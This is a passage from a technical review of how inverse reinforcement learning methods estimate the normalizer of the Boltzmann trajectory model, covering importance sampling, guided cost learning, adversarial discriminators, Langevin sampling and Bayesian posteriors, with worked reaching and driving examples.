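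A related Gaussian approximation concerns the reward weights rather than the trajectories. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine physical corrections of a robot or a simulated car with spoken comments such as "Stay far from the cones!". They score a corrected trajectory by

$$\exp\big(\theta^\top\Delta\Phi-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2\big)$$

where ΔΦ is the change in features, $\xi_H$ the corrected trajectory and $\xi_R$ the robot's own. A language model estimates which features the comment refers to and how their weights should change. With a Gaussian prior this gives a closed-form update, and in simulation it reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals.

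The score has no normalizer. If the features change linearly near $\xi_R$, with derivative matrix $J$, the normalizer is a Gaussian integral with a closed form, and including it would subtract $\lVert J^\top\theta\rVert^2/4\lambda$ from the log-likelihood. This term would penalize large weights, most strongly for features that a small correction can change a lot. Without it, only the prior limits the size of the weights in QuickLAP.

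Other recent studies replace the integral with a sum over a limited set of trajectories, which can include routes on both sides of an obstacle. *HAD-Gen* (2025) generates smooth polynomial paths for each car. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the candidates that its motion planner samples and treats the one closest to the driver's movement as the driver's choice. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate the comparison trajectories by solving optimal control problems, because random ones tend to be less informative.

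## Importance sampling and learned proposal distributions

A sum over a limited set of trajectories approximates the normalizer only if it corrects for how they were selected. If a sampler visits one region ten times as densely as another, each trajectory from the first region should count a tenth as much. Importance sampling makes this correction by drawing trajectories from a proposal distribution $q$ that is easy to sample from, then dividing each trajectory's contribution by its density under $q$. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this requires no derivatives of the reward along the trajectory. A robot can also collect the samples by moving, without a model of its own dynamics.

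### Weighted samples

Let $c_\theta(\tau)=-\beta R_\theta(\tau)$, so that the cost absorbs β. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the normalizer into an average over the proposal:

$$Z(\theta)=\int w_\theta(\tau)\,q(\tau)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}_q[w_\theta(\tau)],\qquad w_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}$$

The estimate $\hat Z$ is the average weight of $M$ samples. It is correct on average for any $M$, provided $q$ is positive wherever $\exp(-c_\theta)$ is. It is also consistent, meaning that it converges to $Z$ as $M$ grows. Differentiating its logarithm gives

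$$\nabla_\theta\log\hat Z=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar w_j\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_j),\qquad \bar w_j=\frac{w_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_k w_\theta(\tau_k)}$$

For a reward that is linear in its features, the learner replaces the expected features in the gradient with a weighted average of the samples' features. The weights $\bar w_j$ are normalized to sum to one, so the learner never needs to compute $Z$. When θ changes, the learner can keep the same samples and recompute only the weights.

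In the reaching task with $\beta w$ = 2 per cm², the exact normalizer on a table is 1.57 cm². If we draw landing points uniformly from a 4 cm square around the target, the density $q$ is 1/16 per cm², so $\hat Z$ is 16 times the average of $\exp(-2\lVert a-g\rVert^2)$. With 100 points, the standard error is about 20%. If the square is 30 cm wide, nearly all the points have negligible weight, and the standard error is 53% even with 1,000 points.

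These errors bias learning. Because the logarithm is concave, $\log\hat Z$ is too low on average. The learner also minimizes the demonstrations' average cost plus $\log\hat Z$, so it tends to select cost functions for which $\hat Z$ underestimates the normalizer.

### Why a fixed proposal fails in many dimensions

The accuracy of $\hat Z$ depends on the second-moment ratio of the weights, $\rho=\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]/\mathbb{E}_q[w]^2$. The relative standard error is $\sqrt{(\rho-1)/M}$, and $M$ weighted samples are about as useful as $M/\rho$ samples from the Boltzmann distribution itself. If all the weights are equal, $\rho=1$ and the weighted samples are as useful as direct ones.

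Suppose the Boltzmann distribution $p$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of $d$ dimensions, and the proposal is a Gaussian with the same center but standard deviation $k\sigma$. Then

$$\rho=\int\frac{p(\tau)^2}{q(\tau)}\,d\tau=\left(\frac{k^2}{\sqrt{2k^2-1}}\right)^d$$

| Width of the proposal relative to the target | ρ in 1 dimension | ρ in 100 dimensions | ρ in 350 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
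| 0.8 | 1.21 | $2\times10^8$ | $8\times10^{28}$ |
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 4.6 | 211 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | $10^8$ | $10^{28}$ |
| 2 | 1.51 | $9\times10^{17}$ | $7\times10^{62}$ |

A proposal 1.5 times as wide as the target wastes only about a sixth of the samples in one dimension, but in 100 dimensions, getting the standard error of $\hat Z$ down to 10% would take $10^{10}$ trajectories. If the proposal is at most 0.71 times as wide as the target, ρ is infinite. If it has the correct width but is shifted by half a standard deviation in every dimension, ρ is $e^{d/4}$, or $7\times10^{10}$ in 100 dimensions.

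The samples miss the target because volume grows fast with distance. In 100 dimensions, Boltzmann trajectories lie about 10σ from the best one, while samples from the wider proposal lie about 15σ away. A typical sample has only about $e^{-22}$ times the average weight. In a typical run with 1,000 samples, a single sample therefore carries more than half the total weight, and the estimate of $Z$ is about 50 times too low. About a million samples are usually enough to get within a factor of two, which is fewer than the variance suggests. But the seven-joint arm, with its 350 action dimensions, would need around $10^{19}$.

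### Early methods with fixed proposals

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the trajectory distribution that stays closest to a baseline distribution $Q$ while approximately matching the demonstrated features. The solution is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{Q(\tau)\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

so $Q$ is the reference measure $p_0$. It comes from running some baseline policy in the real environment. If a different policy generates the samples, the probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both distributions and cancel. The weight is then $\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))$ times the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, all of which the learner knows. The estimate is consistent. If the environment is random, however, the distribution gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, like the other trajectory-level models.

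The sampling policy stays fixed throughout. In their racetrack test, Boularias and colleagues chose actions uniformly at random. On a 50 by 50 grid, 10 such trajectories and 10 demonstrations were enough to learn a reward close to the true one. They also recorded people playing ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. A robot simulation that optimized the learned reward reached a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. The test used 290 features, but it was made easier because some of them indicated whether the ball was in the cup and the search started from slightly altered human movements.

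Other early methods drew samples close to the demonstrations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) generated 50 noisy variations of a demonstrated path. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) used a related path integral method to learn costs for choosing arm postures and planning grasps, and reported better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. Sampling near the demonstrations keeps the samples relevant, but according to *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), both papers suggest dropping the importance weights.

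Without the division by $q$, the average of $\exp(-c_\theta)$ converges to $\int q\exp(-c_\theta)\,d\tau$, which is the normalizer of a Boltzmann model with reference measure $q$. The proposal then accounts for part of the demonstrations' scatter, and the cost accounts only for the rest. In the reaching task, suppose the hand's true standard deviation is 0.5 cm and the samples come from a Gaussian around the target with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The fitted $\beta w$ is then 1.5 per cm² instead of 2. If the samples scatter exactly as much as the demonstrations, the fitted weight is zero, as if the person did not care where the hand landed.

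Finn and colleagues found this error in a simulation with a point mass and 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without importance weights, their method recovered about the right average path but greatly overestimated the variance. With weights, the divergence from the true distribution fell to 231, summed over 100 time steps. That is equivalent to shifting one Gaussian variable by about two standard deviations at every step, although they describe the result as very close.

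### Guided cost learning

The ideal proposal is the Boltzmann distribution itself. Every weight is then exactly $Z$, so a single sample is enough. But we can't construct this proposal in advance, because it depends on the cost we are trying to learn. Guided cost learning, the method that Finn and colleagues propose, improves the proposal and the cost in alternation:

1. The robot runs its current controller and records a few trajectories, five per round in the simulations.
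2. The algorithm adds them to a pool of all earlier samples and updates the cost, which is a neural network, using the weighted gradient.
3. It updates the controller to lower the expected cost while keeping the entropy of its trajectories high.

The last step minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)]-\mathcal H(q)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)-\log Z(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For a given cost, the best proposal is therefore $p_\theta$. The controller does not have to reach it, because the weights correct for the remaining difference as long as that difference is small. In the point-mass test, leaving out the entropy term gave about the right average path but no variance at all.

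The algorithm updates the controller by fitting linear dynamics to the latest samples and running a version of the linear-quadratic recursion on those dynamics. It also limits how much each new controller can differ from the previous one, which keeps the controller from adapting too closely to a poor early estimate of the cost.

#### Pooling the proposals

The samples in the pool come from many controllers. If the algorithm divided each sample's contribution by its density under only the controller that produced it, a rare movement from a narrow controller could dominate the sum. Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density under all the controllers so far. For example, suppose two Gaussian proposals centered at 0 have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the narrow one produces a sample at 2. Dividing by the narrow density alone would multiply the sample's contribution by about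 3,700. Dividing by the average density multiplies it by about 16.5, because the wide proposal often produces samples near 2.

#### When the loss has no minimum

Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the loss can fall without limit, and that it often did. A reach with two demonstrations and two samples shows how. The demonstrations land at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.8 cm² from the target, and the samples land at 1 and 4 cm². The samples come from the 4 cm square. With β = 1, the estimated loss is

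$$0.5\,w+\log\left(\frac{16}{2}\left(e^{-w}+e^{-4w}\right)\right)$$

When $w$ is large, the second term is approximately $-w$ plus a constant, so the loss falls by about 0.5 for each unit of $w$. No sample is as close to the target as the average demonstration, so the learner can always lower its loss by penalizing distance more heavily. The true normalizer prevents this because it includes landing points closer to the target than any demonstration.

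| Weight $w$ (per cm²) | Exact loss | Estimated from two samples | Estimated with the demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 3.84 | −2.92 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 46.5 | −47.9 | 31.4 |

In the right-hand column, the samples also include the demonstrations, which are given the same density of 1/16 per cm² for simplicity. The estimate of $Z$ now contains a term for the lowest-cost demonstration. Raising $w$ can make that term negligible only by raising that demonstration's cost, and the average cost of the demonstrations is at least as high, so the loss cannot fall forever. It is lowest at a $w$ of about 1.4 per cm², while the exact loss is lowest at 2.

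The same failure is almost certain in the 100-dimensional example. The demonstrations have an average squared distance of 100σ² from the best trajectory, while the closest of 1,000 samples typically has a squared distance of about 137σ². If the sample set doesn't include demonstrations, the best fit is an infinitely steep cost.

The remedy requires the density from which a person draws demonstrations. Nobody knows this density, so Finn and colleagues approximate it with a single Gaussian. If that Gaussian is wrong, the demonstrations get the wrong weights, and collecting more samples does not make $\hat Z$ converge to $Z$. The effect was modest in the point-mass test, raising the divergence from 231 to 273, but the demonstrations in that test came from Gaussian distributions.

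Gaussian controllers also tend to miss alternative routes. In the chair example, a controller centered on the left route would have to deviate by 12 standard deviations to sample the right one. In theory the weights would correct for this after enough samples, but in practice $\hat Z$ is half the correct value, the same error as in the Laplace approximation.

### How local the learned costs were

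Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a robot with seven-joint arms. People guided the arm by hand to demonstrate placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. The table compares the results with those of Boularias and colleagues' fixed-proposal method, which Finn and colleagues extended to neural network costs. For pouring, the percentage is the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

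| Task and type of cost | Fixed proposal | Guided cost learning: its own controller | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Adapting the proposal helped. In simulations of reaching and peg insertion, giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not improve them, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. This is expected from the second-moment ratio, since doubling the number of samples makes no useful difference if ρ is $10^8$.

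The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters most for inferring what people want. The controller in the middle column improved together with the cost, so the cost only had to be right near the movements that controller was making at the time. With a new controller, which starts elsewhere and has only the finished cost to guide it, about two thirds of the almonds missed the cup. The cost therefore gave little information about movements far from those the earlier controllers had sampled. The closest comparison between the learned costs themselves is 34% against 10%, a much smaller gap than 84.7% against 10%.

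Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the cost function is local and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function. This is reasonable for teaching a robot to pour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the cost function to predict or explain a person's behavior in a new situation.

Part of the cost also reflects the researchers' assumptions rather than the demonstrations. They penalized sudden changes in the slope of the cost over time and pushed the cost to fall steadily along each demonstration. In simulation, the robot could not insert a peg without the smoothness penalty. A steadily falling cost makes sense for placing a dish, where the hand keeps getting closer to the goal, but it would make less sense for stirring a pot.

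### A classifier that learns the normalizer

Generative adversarial networks train a generator to produce realistic data alongside a discriminator that learns to tell the generator's samples from real data. If half of the examples are real, with density $p$, and half are generated, with density $q$, the best discriminator assigns each example a probability $p/(p+q)$ of being real.

In their paper on adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues put the Boltzmann model in place of $p$:

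$$D(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{\tfrac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))+q(\tau)},\qquad \log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)}=-c_\theta(\tau)-\log q(\tau)-\log Z$$

The discriminator uses the known $q$ and a learned cost. In its log-odds, $\log Z$ is a constant offset that training can adjust like any other parameter, so fitting a classifier replaces computing the integral.

Take the reaching task again, with samples from the 4 cm square. For a hand that lands exactly on the target, the correct offset gives a 91% probability that the reach is a demonstration. If $Z$ were twice its true value, this probability would be 84%, and it would be too low at every other point as well. Training corrects the offset until the discriminator's average output over the equal mixture is one half. At that point, Finn and colleagues prove,

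$$Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{\tfrac1{2Z}\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))+\tfrac12q(\tau)}\right]$$

where μ is the equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. This is the importance-sampling estimate with demonstrations in the sample set, using the current model as the density of the demonstrations. They also prove that the gradient for θ is the same as in guided cost learning, and that the generator's loss is the controller's loss plus a constant.

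They describe the estimate of $Z$ as unbiased, but that requires the density assumed for the demonstrations to be correct, which here happens once the model matches the person's behavior. If no cost in the family can match that behavior, the learned offset generally differs from the log-normalizer of the fitted cost, however much data there is.

The classifier also prevents a single sample from dominating the gradient, because each example's weight is proportional to $D(\tau)$, which cannot exceed one. But if the proposal is so bad that the discriminator separates demonstrations from samples almost perfectly, both parts of the gradient shrink toward zero and learning stalls. In the 100-dimensional example with a proposal 1.5 times too wide, a typical demonstration has odds of about $e^{13}$ of being real, and a typical sample has odds of about $e^{-22}$. This may help explain why the version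 that classifies whole trajectories performs poorly in practice, as Gleave and Toyer report.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer present as the more successful alternative, classifies individual state-action pairs. Its discriminator is $\exp f/(\exp f+\pi)$, where π is the sampler's probability density for the action in that state. It has no offset because at the optimum $f$ equals the log-density of the demonstrator's policy, whose exponential already integrates to one over actions. This log-density is the soft value of the action minus the soft value of the state, so $f$ already includes future consequences, as does the fitted reward that Cao and colleagues analyzed. Separating the reward from those consequences requires further assumptions, including deterministic dynamics.

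Generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular related method, uses an ordinary discriminator that does not include the density $q$. When the generator succeeds, this discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Finn and colleagues point out that the cost cannot be recovered from this discriminator, so the method yields only a policy.

### Optimal trajectories instead of random ones

In the 2025 algorithm by Mehrdad and colleagues, which researchers have since applied to human reaching, an optimal control solver replaces the random sampler. In each round, the solver finds the best trajectory under the current cost, and that trajectory becomes a new alternative to the demonstration. Aghasadeghi and Bretl did something similar in 2011, when they added the optimal trajectory to their 50 noisy ones after every update. The new algorithm starts without any random samples. Its normalizer is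 a finite sum,

$$Z=\exp(-C(\tau^*))+\sum_i\exp(-C(\tau_i))$$

where $\tau^*$ is the demonstration and the $\tau_i$ are the solver's trajectories.

Mehrdad and colleagues write the cost as $C=\omega^\top\Phi$, with a vector of features Φ and weights ω. To find a change Δω, they weight each trajectory by $\gamma_i=\exp(-\omega^\top(\Phi_i-\Phi^*))$, so trajectories with a high cost under the current ω count less. Multiplying $\gamma_i$ by $\exp(-\Delta\omega^\top(\Phi_i-\Phi^*))$ gives the same exponential with the updated weights $\omega+\Delta\omega$. The factors $\gamma_i$ come from expanding the sum around the current ω. They do not correct for how the solver chose the trajectories, although Mehrdad and colleagues compare them to the importance weights of guided cost learning.

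The sum is therefore not a consistent estimate of the integral, even if the solver runs longer. Optimal trajectories show where the peaks of different cost functions are but not how wide they are, and in the reaching task the width determined the weight $w$. The algorithm treats the demonstration as a choice from a small set of trajectories, and the paper that introduced it notes that trajectories outside this set may be more probable than the demonstration.

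When the sum includes only the latest trajectory, as in most of the paper's experiments, the loss is $\log(1+\exp(-\omega^\top(\Phi_1-\Phi^*)))$. Once the demonstration has a lower cost than the alternative, scaling up all the weights brings this loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the scale of the weights is set by penalties on each change or limits on the weights rather than by the data. The algorithm also accepts a step only if the new optimal trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. It is therefore a way to find a cost function whose optimum resembles the demonstration, which is useful for planning but does not measure how variable the person's behavior is.

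In a simulation, a seven-joint arm had to reach a target among four boxes, with 37 cost features. The algorithm used 14 trajectories, compared with 55 for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method and 20 for an early path integral method, which left the arm almost motionless. The true cost of the algorithm's movement was 14% above the optimum, compared with 18% for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method. When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the obstacles and the target, the cost was twice the optimum, although the arm avoided the obstacles and the supposedly optimal movement hit them. The demonstrations came from the same kind of solver that the algorithm uses, so the experiments do not show how well it works with human variability.

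### A bound in place of the normalizer

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) updates a cost after every new observation, for instance to track an adversary's goals in real time. The logarithm of a sum makes this difficult because it ties all the samples together. The paper therefore bounds the logarithm of the average weight by the average of the logarithms plus a constant, which requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers. The logarithm of a weight is $-c_\theta(\tau)-\log q(\tau)$, and since $q$ does not depend on θ during an update, its term drops out. The learner then minimizes the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples, with one sample for each demonstration. It can process the pairs one at a time, using an update similar to a Kalman filter that keeps a running estimate of the curvature.

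This loss contains no estimate of $Z$. The gap between the logarithm of the average weight and the average of the log weights is 22 in the 100-dimensional example, and it varies with θ, so the minimum of the bound need not be near the minimum of the true loss. In the reaching task, the loss is $w$ times the difference between the mean squared distance of the demonstrations and that of the samples. If the samples scatter more than the demonstrations, the loss falls without limit as $w$ grows. The method has to rely on a bounded cost, a penalty on large steps and continual updates of the sampler.

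If the sampler followed the Boltzmann distribution for the current θ, the gradient would be right on average, because the features of unweighted samples would average to their expected values. In their experiments, Ghanem and colleagues instead use a controller that draws commands from a Gaussian with a fixed covariance. Raising $w$ does not reduce the scatter of those commands as the Boltzmann model predicts, so the demonstrations' variability no longer determines the scale of the cost.

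On four simulated control tasks, the method had the highest average score during training, on a scale where the expert scores 1. It scored 0.68 on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, while guided cost learning scored 0.25. On a running robot, the method scored 0.50 and guided cost learning scored −0.23. On a hopping robot, the method scored 0.80, practically tied with its best competitor. These averages include every training episode, so they mostly show that the method learns quickly. The demonstrators were trained policies, and the scores measure how well the method imitates them, not whether the learned cost is correct.

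### Flow and diffusion policies as samplers

Diffusion and flow policies transform random noise step by step into an action. This lets them represent distributions with several peaks, so they can sample routes on both sides of an obstacle. They seem well suited as proposals for the Boltzmann model, but importance weights also require the density $q(\tau)$, and computing it is harder than drawing a sample.

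For a flow policy, the log-density of an action is the log-density of the initial noise plus a correction for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space. The correction is an integral with no closed form. Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, train a second network to approximate it. They also review three earlier diffusion policies. GenPO is invertible and has an exact density. DIME provides only a bound on its entropy, which becomes loose when the policy takes few steps. MaxEntDP relies on numerical integration, which takes a lot of compute.

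The weights give a consistent estimate of $Z$ if they use the exact proposal density $q$, but with an approximate density $\tilde q$ the estimate converges to $\int\exp(-c_\theta)\,q/\tilde q\,d\tau$. If $\tilde q$ is 10% too high for every action, $\hat Z$ is about 117 times too low for trajectories of 50 actions. An error that is the same for every trajectory cancels when the learner normalizes the weights. If the approximation is better for some movements than for others, some trajectories get too much weight, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this.

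Dong and colleagues tested their policy on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the policy only has to approximate a Boltzmann distribution over single actions. It performed as well as or better than earlier diffusion policies with fewer steps and less computing time; most of those policies need 10 to 20 steps per action. Learning a cost would be harder, because errors in the density would multiply over a whole trajectory and feed back into the cost. Markov chain methods such as Langevin sampling avoid this problem because they can draw from the Boltzmann distribution without computing a proposal's density.

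## Markov chain sampling and Bayesian inference with an unknown normalizer

A Markov chain generates samples by repeatedly making random changes to one trajectory. It can sample from the Boltzmann distribution using only differences in reward, without computing the normalizer. A chain can also sample the reward parameters θ, but then the normalizer no longer cancels, because it changes with θ.

### Sampling trajectories from reward differences

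The Metropolis algorithm starts from any trajectory τ and proposes a random change to a new one, τ′. If the proposal is symmetric, meaning that the reverse change is equally likely, the algorithm accepts τ′ with probability

$$\min\{1,\ \exp(\beta(R(\tau')-R(\tau)))\}$$

and otherwise counts τ again. The formula is a ratio of two densities with the same $Z$, which cancels. In the reaching task with $\beta w$ = 2 per cm², a move from 0.5 cm to 1 cm away from the target lowers β times the reward by 1.5, so the algorithm accepts it 22% of the time. It always accepts the move back.

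This rule leaves the Boltzmann distribution unchanged. If τ is ten times as probable as τ′, the chain is at τ ten times as often but accepts only a tenth of the proposed moves to τ′. Moves in the two directions are then equally frequent, a property called detailed balance. A long enough chain therefore produces samples from the Boltzmann distribution if it can reach every region.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that large random jumps lead to many rejections and small ones produce nearly identical samples. For a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the algorithm accepts a jump of one standard deviation in every dimension about once in 400,000 tries. With jumps of 0.24 standard deviations in each dimension, it accepts 23% of them, and the chain needs roughly 75 proposals to move one standard deviation in each dimension. The number of proposals grows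 in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the number of samples that importance sampling needs grows exponentially.

### Langevin sampling of action sequences

Langevin sampling uses the slope of the reward to choose better moves. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, apply it to driving. They assume known, deterministic dynamics, so a sequence of actions $u$ fixes the trajectory. With β absorbed into the cost $C_\theta$, each step is

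$$u_{s+1}=u_s-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\nabla_u C_\theta(u_s)+\delta z_s$$

where $z_s$ is standard Gaussian noise and δ sets the step size. The gradient moves the actions toward lower cost and the noise keeps them from settling at the minimum. $Z$ does not depend on $u$, so it does not appear in the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation through time computes how each action affects all later costs.

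Training alternates between sampling a trajectory for each recorded driving situation and updating θ using the difference between the features of the sampled and recorded trajectories. The update uses the usual likelihood gradient, with the features of the samples in place of the expected features.

Xu and colleagues used 44,000 four-second trajectories from a highway in Massachusetts and 96,512 five-second trajectories from US-101. Their basic cost function is a weighted sum of ten features, such as distance from the lane center and deviation from the speed limit. They also tested two versions that replace the sampled trajectory with an optimized one. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted position in meters.

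| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | US-101, after 3 s | US-101, after 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 3.08 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 2.80 | 4.53 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.98 | 1.28 | 2.36 |
| Optimized by a linear-quadratic solver | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| Optimized by gradient descent | 0.66 | 1.15 | 2.14 |
| Langevin samples, average | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.86 |

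Xu and colleagues attribute the Laplace method's poor result to its inaccuracy for complex costs. But the optimized versions, which ignore the spread of trajectories, also beat it by a wide margin, so the benefit probably came mainly from comparing each recorded drive with more distant alternatives, and less from estimating the normalizer well. Sampling improved on the better optimizer by 3% in Massachusetts and by under 1% on US-101 after four seconds. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network helped more, lowering the Massachusetts error from 0.64 to 0.57 m. The adversarial method's policy also had to work without the hand-designed features.

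These errors measure how close the predictions are to the recorded path, but they are a poor test of whether the model predicts the right amount of variability.

### The bias of short chains

Xu and colleagues run the chain for 64 steps, which takes about 0.1 seconds, and leave out the accept-or-reject step. Both shortcuts change the distribution of the samples.

Alquier, Friel and colleagues (2014) explain in *Noisy Monte Carlo* that a chain with a finite step size δ may not converge to the intended distribution without the accept-or-reject step. If the intended distribution is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the chain's variance settles at $\sigma^2/(1-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$. With σ = 0.5 cm and δ = 0.2 cm, this is about 4% too large. The chain diverges once δ reaches 2σ. Xu and colleagues also cap the size of each step because large gradients sometimes broke the simulation, and this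 distorts the samples further.

Limiting the number of steps causes larger errors in directions where the cost is nearly flat. Suppose a person's choices have a variance of 10 in some direction, so the cost has a curvature of 0.1, and the chain starts at their average. After 64 steps with δ = 0.2, the samples have a variance of only 2.3. With no cost at all, the variance would still be only 2.6. To match the person's variance of 10, the learner has to lower the curvature to about −0.9. The short chain then reproduces the variance of the demonstrations, but the learned cost falls with distance from the average, so its normalizer is infinite.

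Researchers have seen this kind of failure in models that generate images. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) found that short chains produced realistic images, while long chains run on the same learned energy produced oversaturated ones with much lower energy than the data. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) treats the output of the short chain as the model. That works for generating images, but the energy alone then does not reliably describe the data. This is a problem for inverse optimal control, where the energy is the cost that the analyst wants to know.

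The driving chains seem not to have converged either. In one comparison, the prediction error fell from 0.746 m with 8 steps to 0.709 m with 16, 0.672 m with 32 and 0.636 m with 64. Each doubling lowered the error by about 0.037 m, whereas lengthening a converged chain would make no difference. Xu and colleagues also recommend using the same step size and number of steps for training and testing, as one would expect if the learned cost had adapted to the chain.

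A better starting point reduces the number of steps the chain needs. Xu and colleagues train a second network to propose initial trajectories, and 8 steps from these proposals gave the same error as 32 steps without them. Contrastive divergence instead starts the chain at the demonstrations. In the Gaussian example, this removes the bias from stopping early, because a chain that starts with the right variance keeps that variance.

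But a short chain that starts at a demonstration rarely crosses to another route, such as the other side of an obstacle. Like the Laplace approximation, it therefore gives the learner no signal when the learned cost of that route is too low.

*Control-Gibbs Distribution* (2026) studies Langevin sampling for control with a known objective. It proves that the samples are within a chosen error of optimal, and notes that a finite number of iterations makes near-optimal solutions more likely in practice. This helps a controller, but a learner that used such samples to estimate human variability would underestimate it.

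#### Optimized trajectories in place of samples

Xu and colleagues justify their optimized trajectories as samples at zero temperature, the limit as β goes to infinity. With a linear cost, learning stops when the average features of the optimized trajectories match those of the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this approach does not model variability, since their aim is to learn a cost that produces good driving.

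In the reaching task, the optimized reach lands on the target for any weight $w$. Real reaches miss, so the learner lowers $w$ until it is zero, as it would if it dropped $Z$.

### Why the posterior is doubly intractable

For $K$ independent demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$P(\theta\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)=\frac{1}{P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)}\cdot\frac{P(\theta)\exp\left(\beta\sum_i R_\theta(\tau_i)\right)}{Z(\theta)^K}$$

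The posterior over the reward parameters θ contains two integrals. $P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)$ is an integral over all reward parameters, and $Z(\theta)$ is an integral over all trajectories. In a Metropolis chain over θ, $P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)$ cancels because it is the same for every θ, but the acceptance ratio for a move from θ to θ′ still contains $(Z(\theta)/Z(\theta'))^K$.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call such posteriors doubly intractable because the Markov chain needs infinitely many iterations to be exact and each iteration requires an infeasible computation. They note that approximating the ratio of normalizers can give useful results, but the chain then generally has the wrong stationary distribution.

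### Ignoring, sampling or maximizing

Hoegerman and Losey compare three common ways to handle $Z$ in reward learning. The first sets it to 1. The second averages $\exp(\beta R_\theta)$ over trajectories drawn uniformly at random. This estimates $Z$ divided by the volume of trajectory space, which is enough because the volume does not depend on θ. The third replaces $Z$ with the largest value of $\exp(\beta R_\theta)$ over all trajectories.

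In the cup example, the reward for holding the cup at angle $s$ is either $-5(s+1)$, which favors horizontal, or $-(\pi/2-s)$, which favors vertical. The table gives the belief in the horizontal reward, starting from even odds.

| Demonstrated angle and β | Exact Z | Z ignored | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, β = 1 | 95% | 3% | 83% |
| 15°, β = 1 | 80% | 1% | 50% |
| 15°, β = 5 | 83% | 0% | 50% |

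For linear rewards with θ of length 1, Hoegerman and Losey claim that $Z$ is the same for every θ, and so can be ignored, only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centered at zero. That condition is too narrow. $Z$ is also constant for a filled ball with trajectories spread evenly through it, and more generally whenever trajectories are spread over feature space in the same way in every direction. Ordinary features such as distance from a table rarely meet even this broader condition, so in practice $Z$ usually cannot be ignored.

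The table has no sampling column because the values vary from run to run. With ten samples, the estimated normalizer of the horizontal reward has a standard error of 32% at β = 0.5 and 136% at β = 5, because fewer random angles fall near the peak at the higher β. This agrees with Hoegerman and Losey's finding that sampling is more accurate than the maximum for small β and less accurate for large β.

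#### Why a large β does not rescue the maximum

Hoegerman and Losey also claim that the error from using the maximum goes to zero as β grows, but a demonstration at 15 degrees in their own example contradicts this. That angle is equally far below the best reward under both candidates, so using the maximum gives each candidate 50% at every β, while the correct belief in the horizontal reward approaches 83%. The horizontal reward is five times as steep, so its peak is narrower and leaves fewer good alternatives, but the maximum depends only on the peak's height. For most other angles, the belief still converges to the correct one because the growing difference in exponents outweighs the constant factor of five.

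The proof replaces the integral with a finite sum over the best trajectory and $N$ others. As β grows, the largest term dominates a finite sum, but a continuous space always contains trajectories so close to the best one that their exponentials are almost as large. For a smooth peak inside the space, the Laplace approximation to the integral at large β is the integrand's maximum times $(2\pi/\beta)^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det A}$, where $A$ is the curvature of the reward at the peak. The factor with β is the same for every θ and cancels, but the determinant usually depends on θ and does not cancel.

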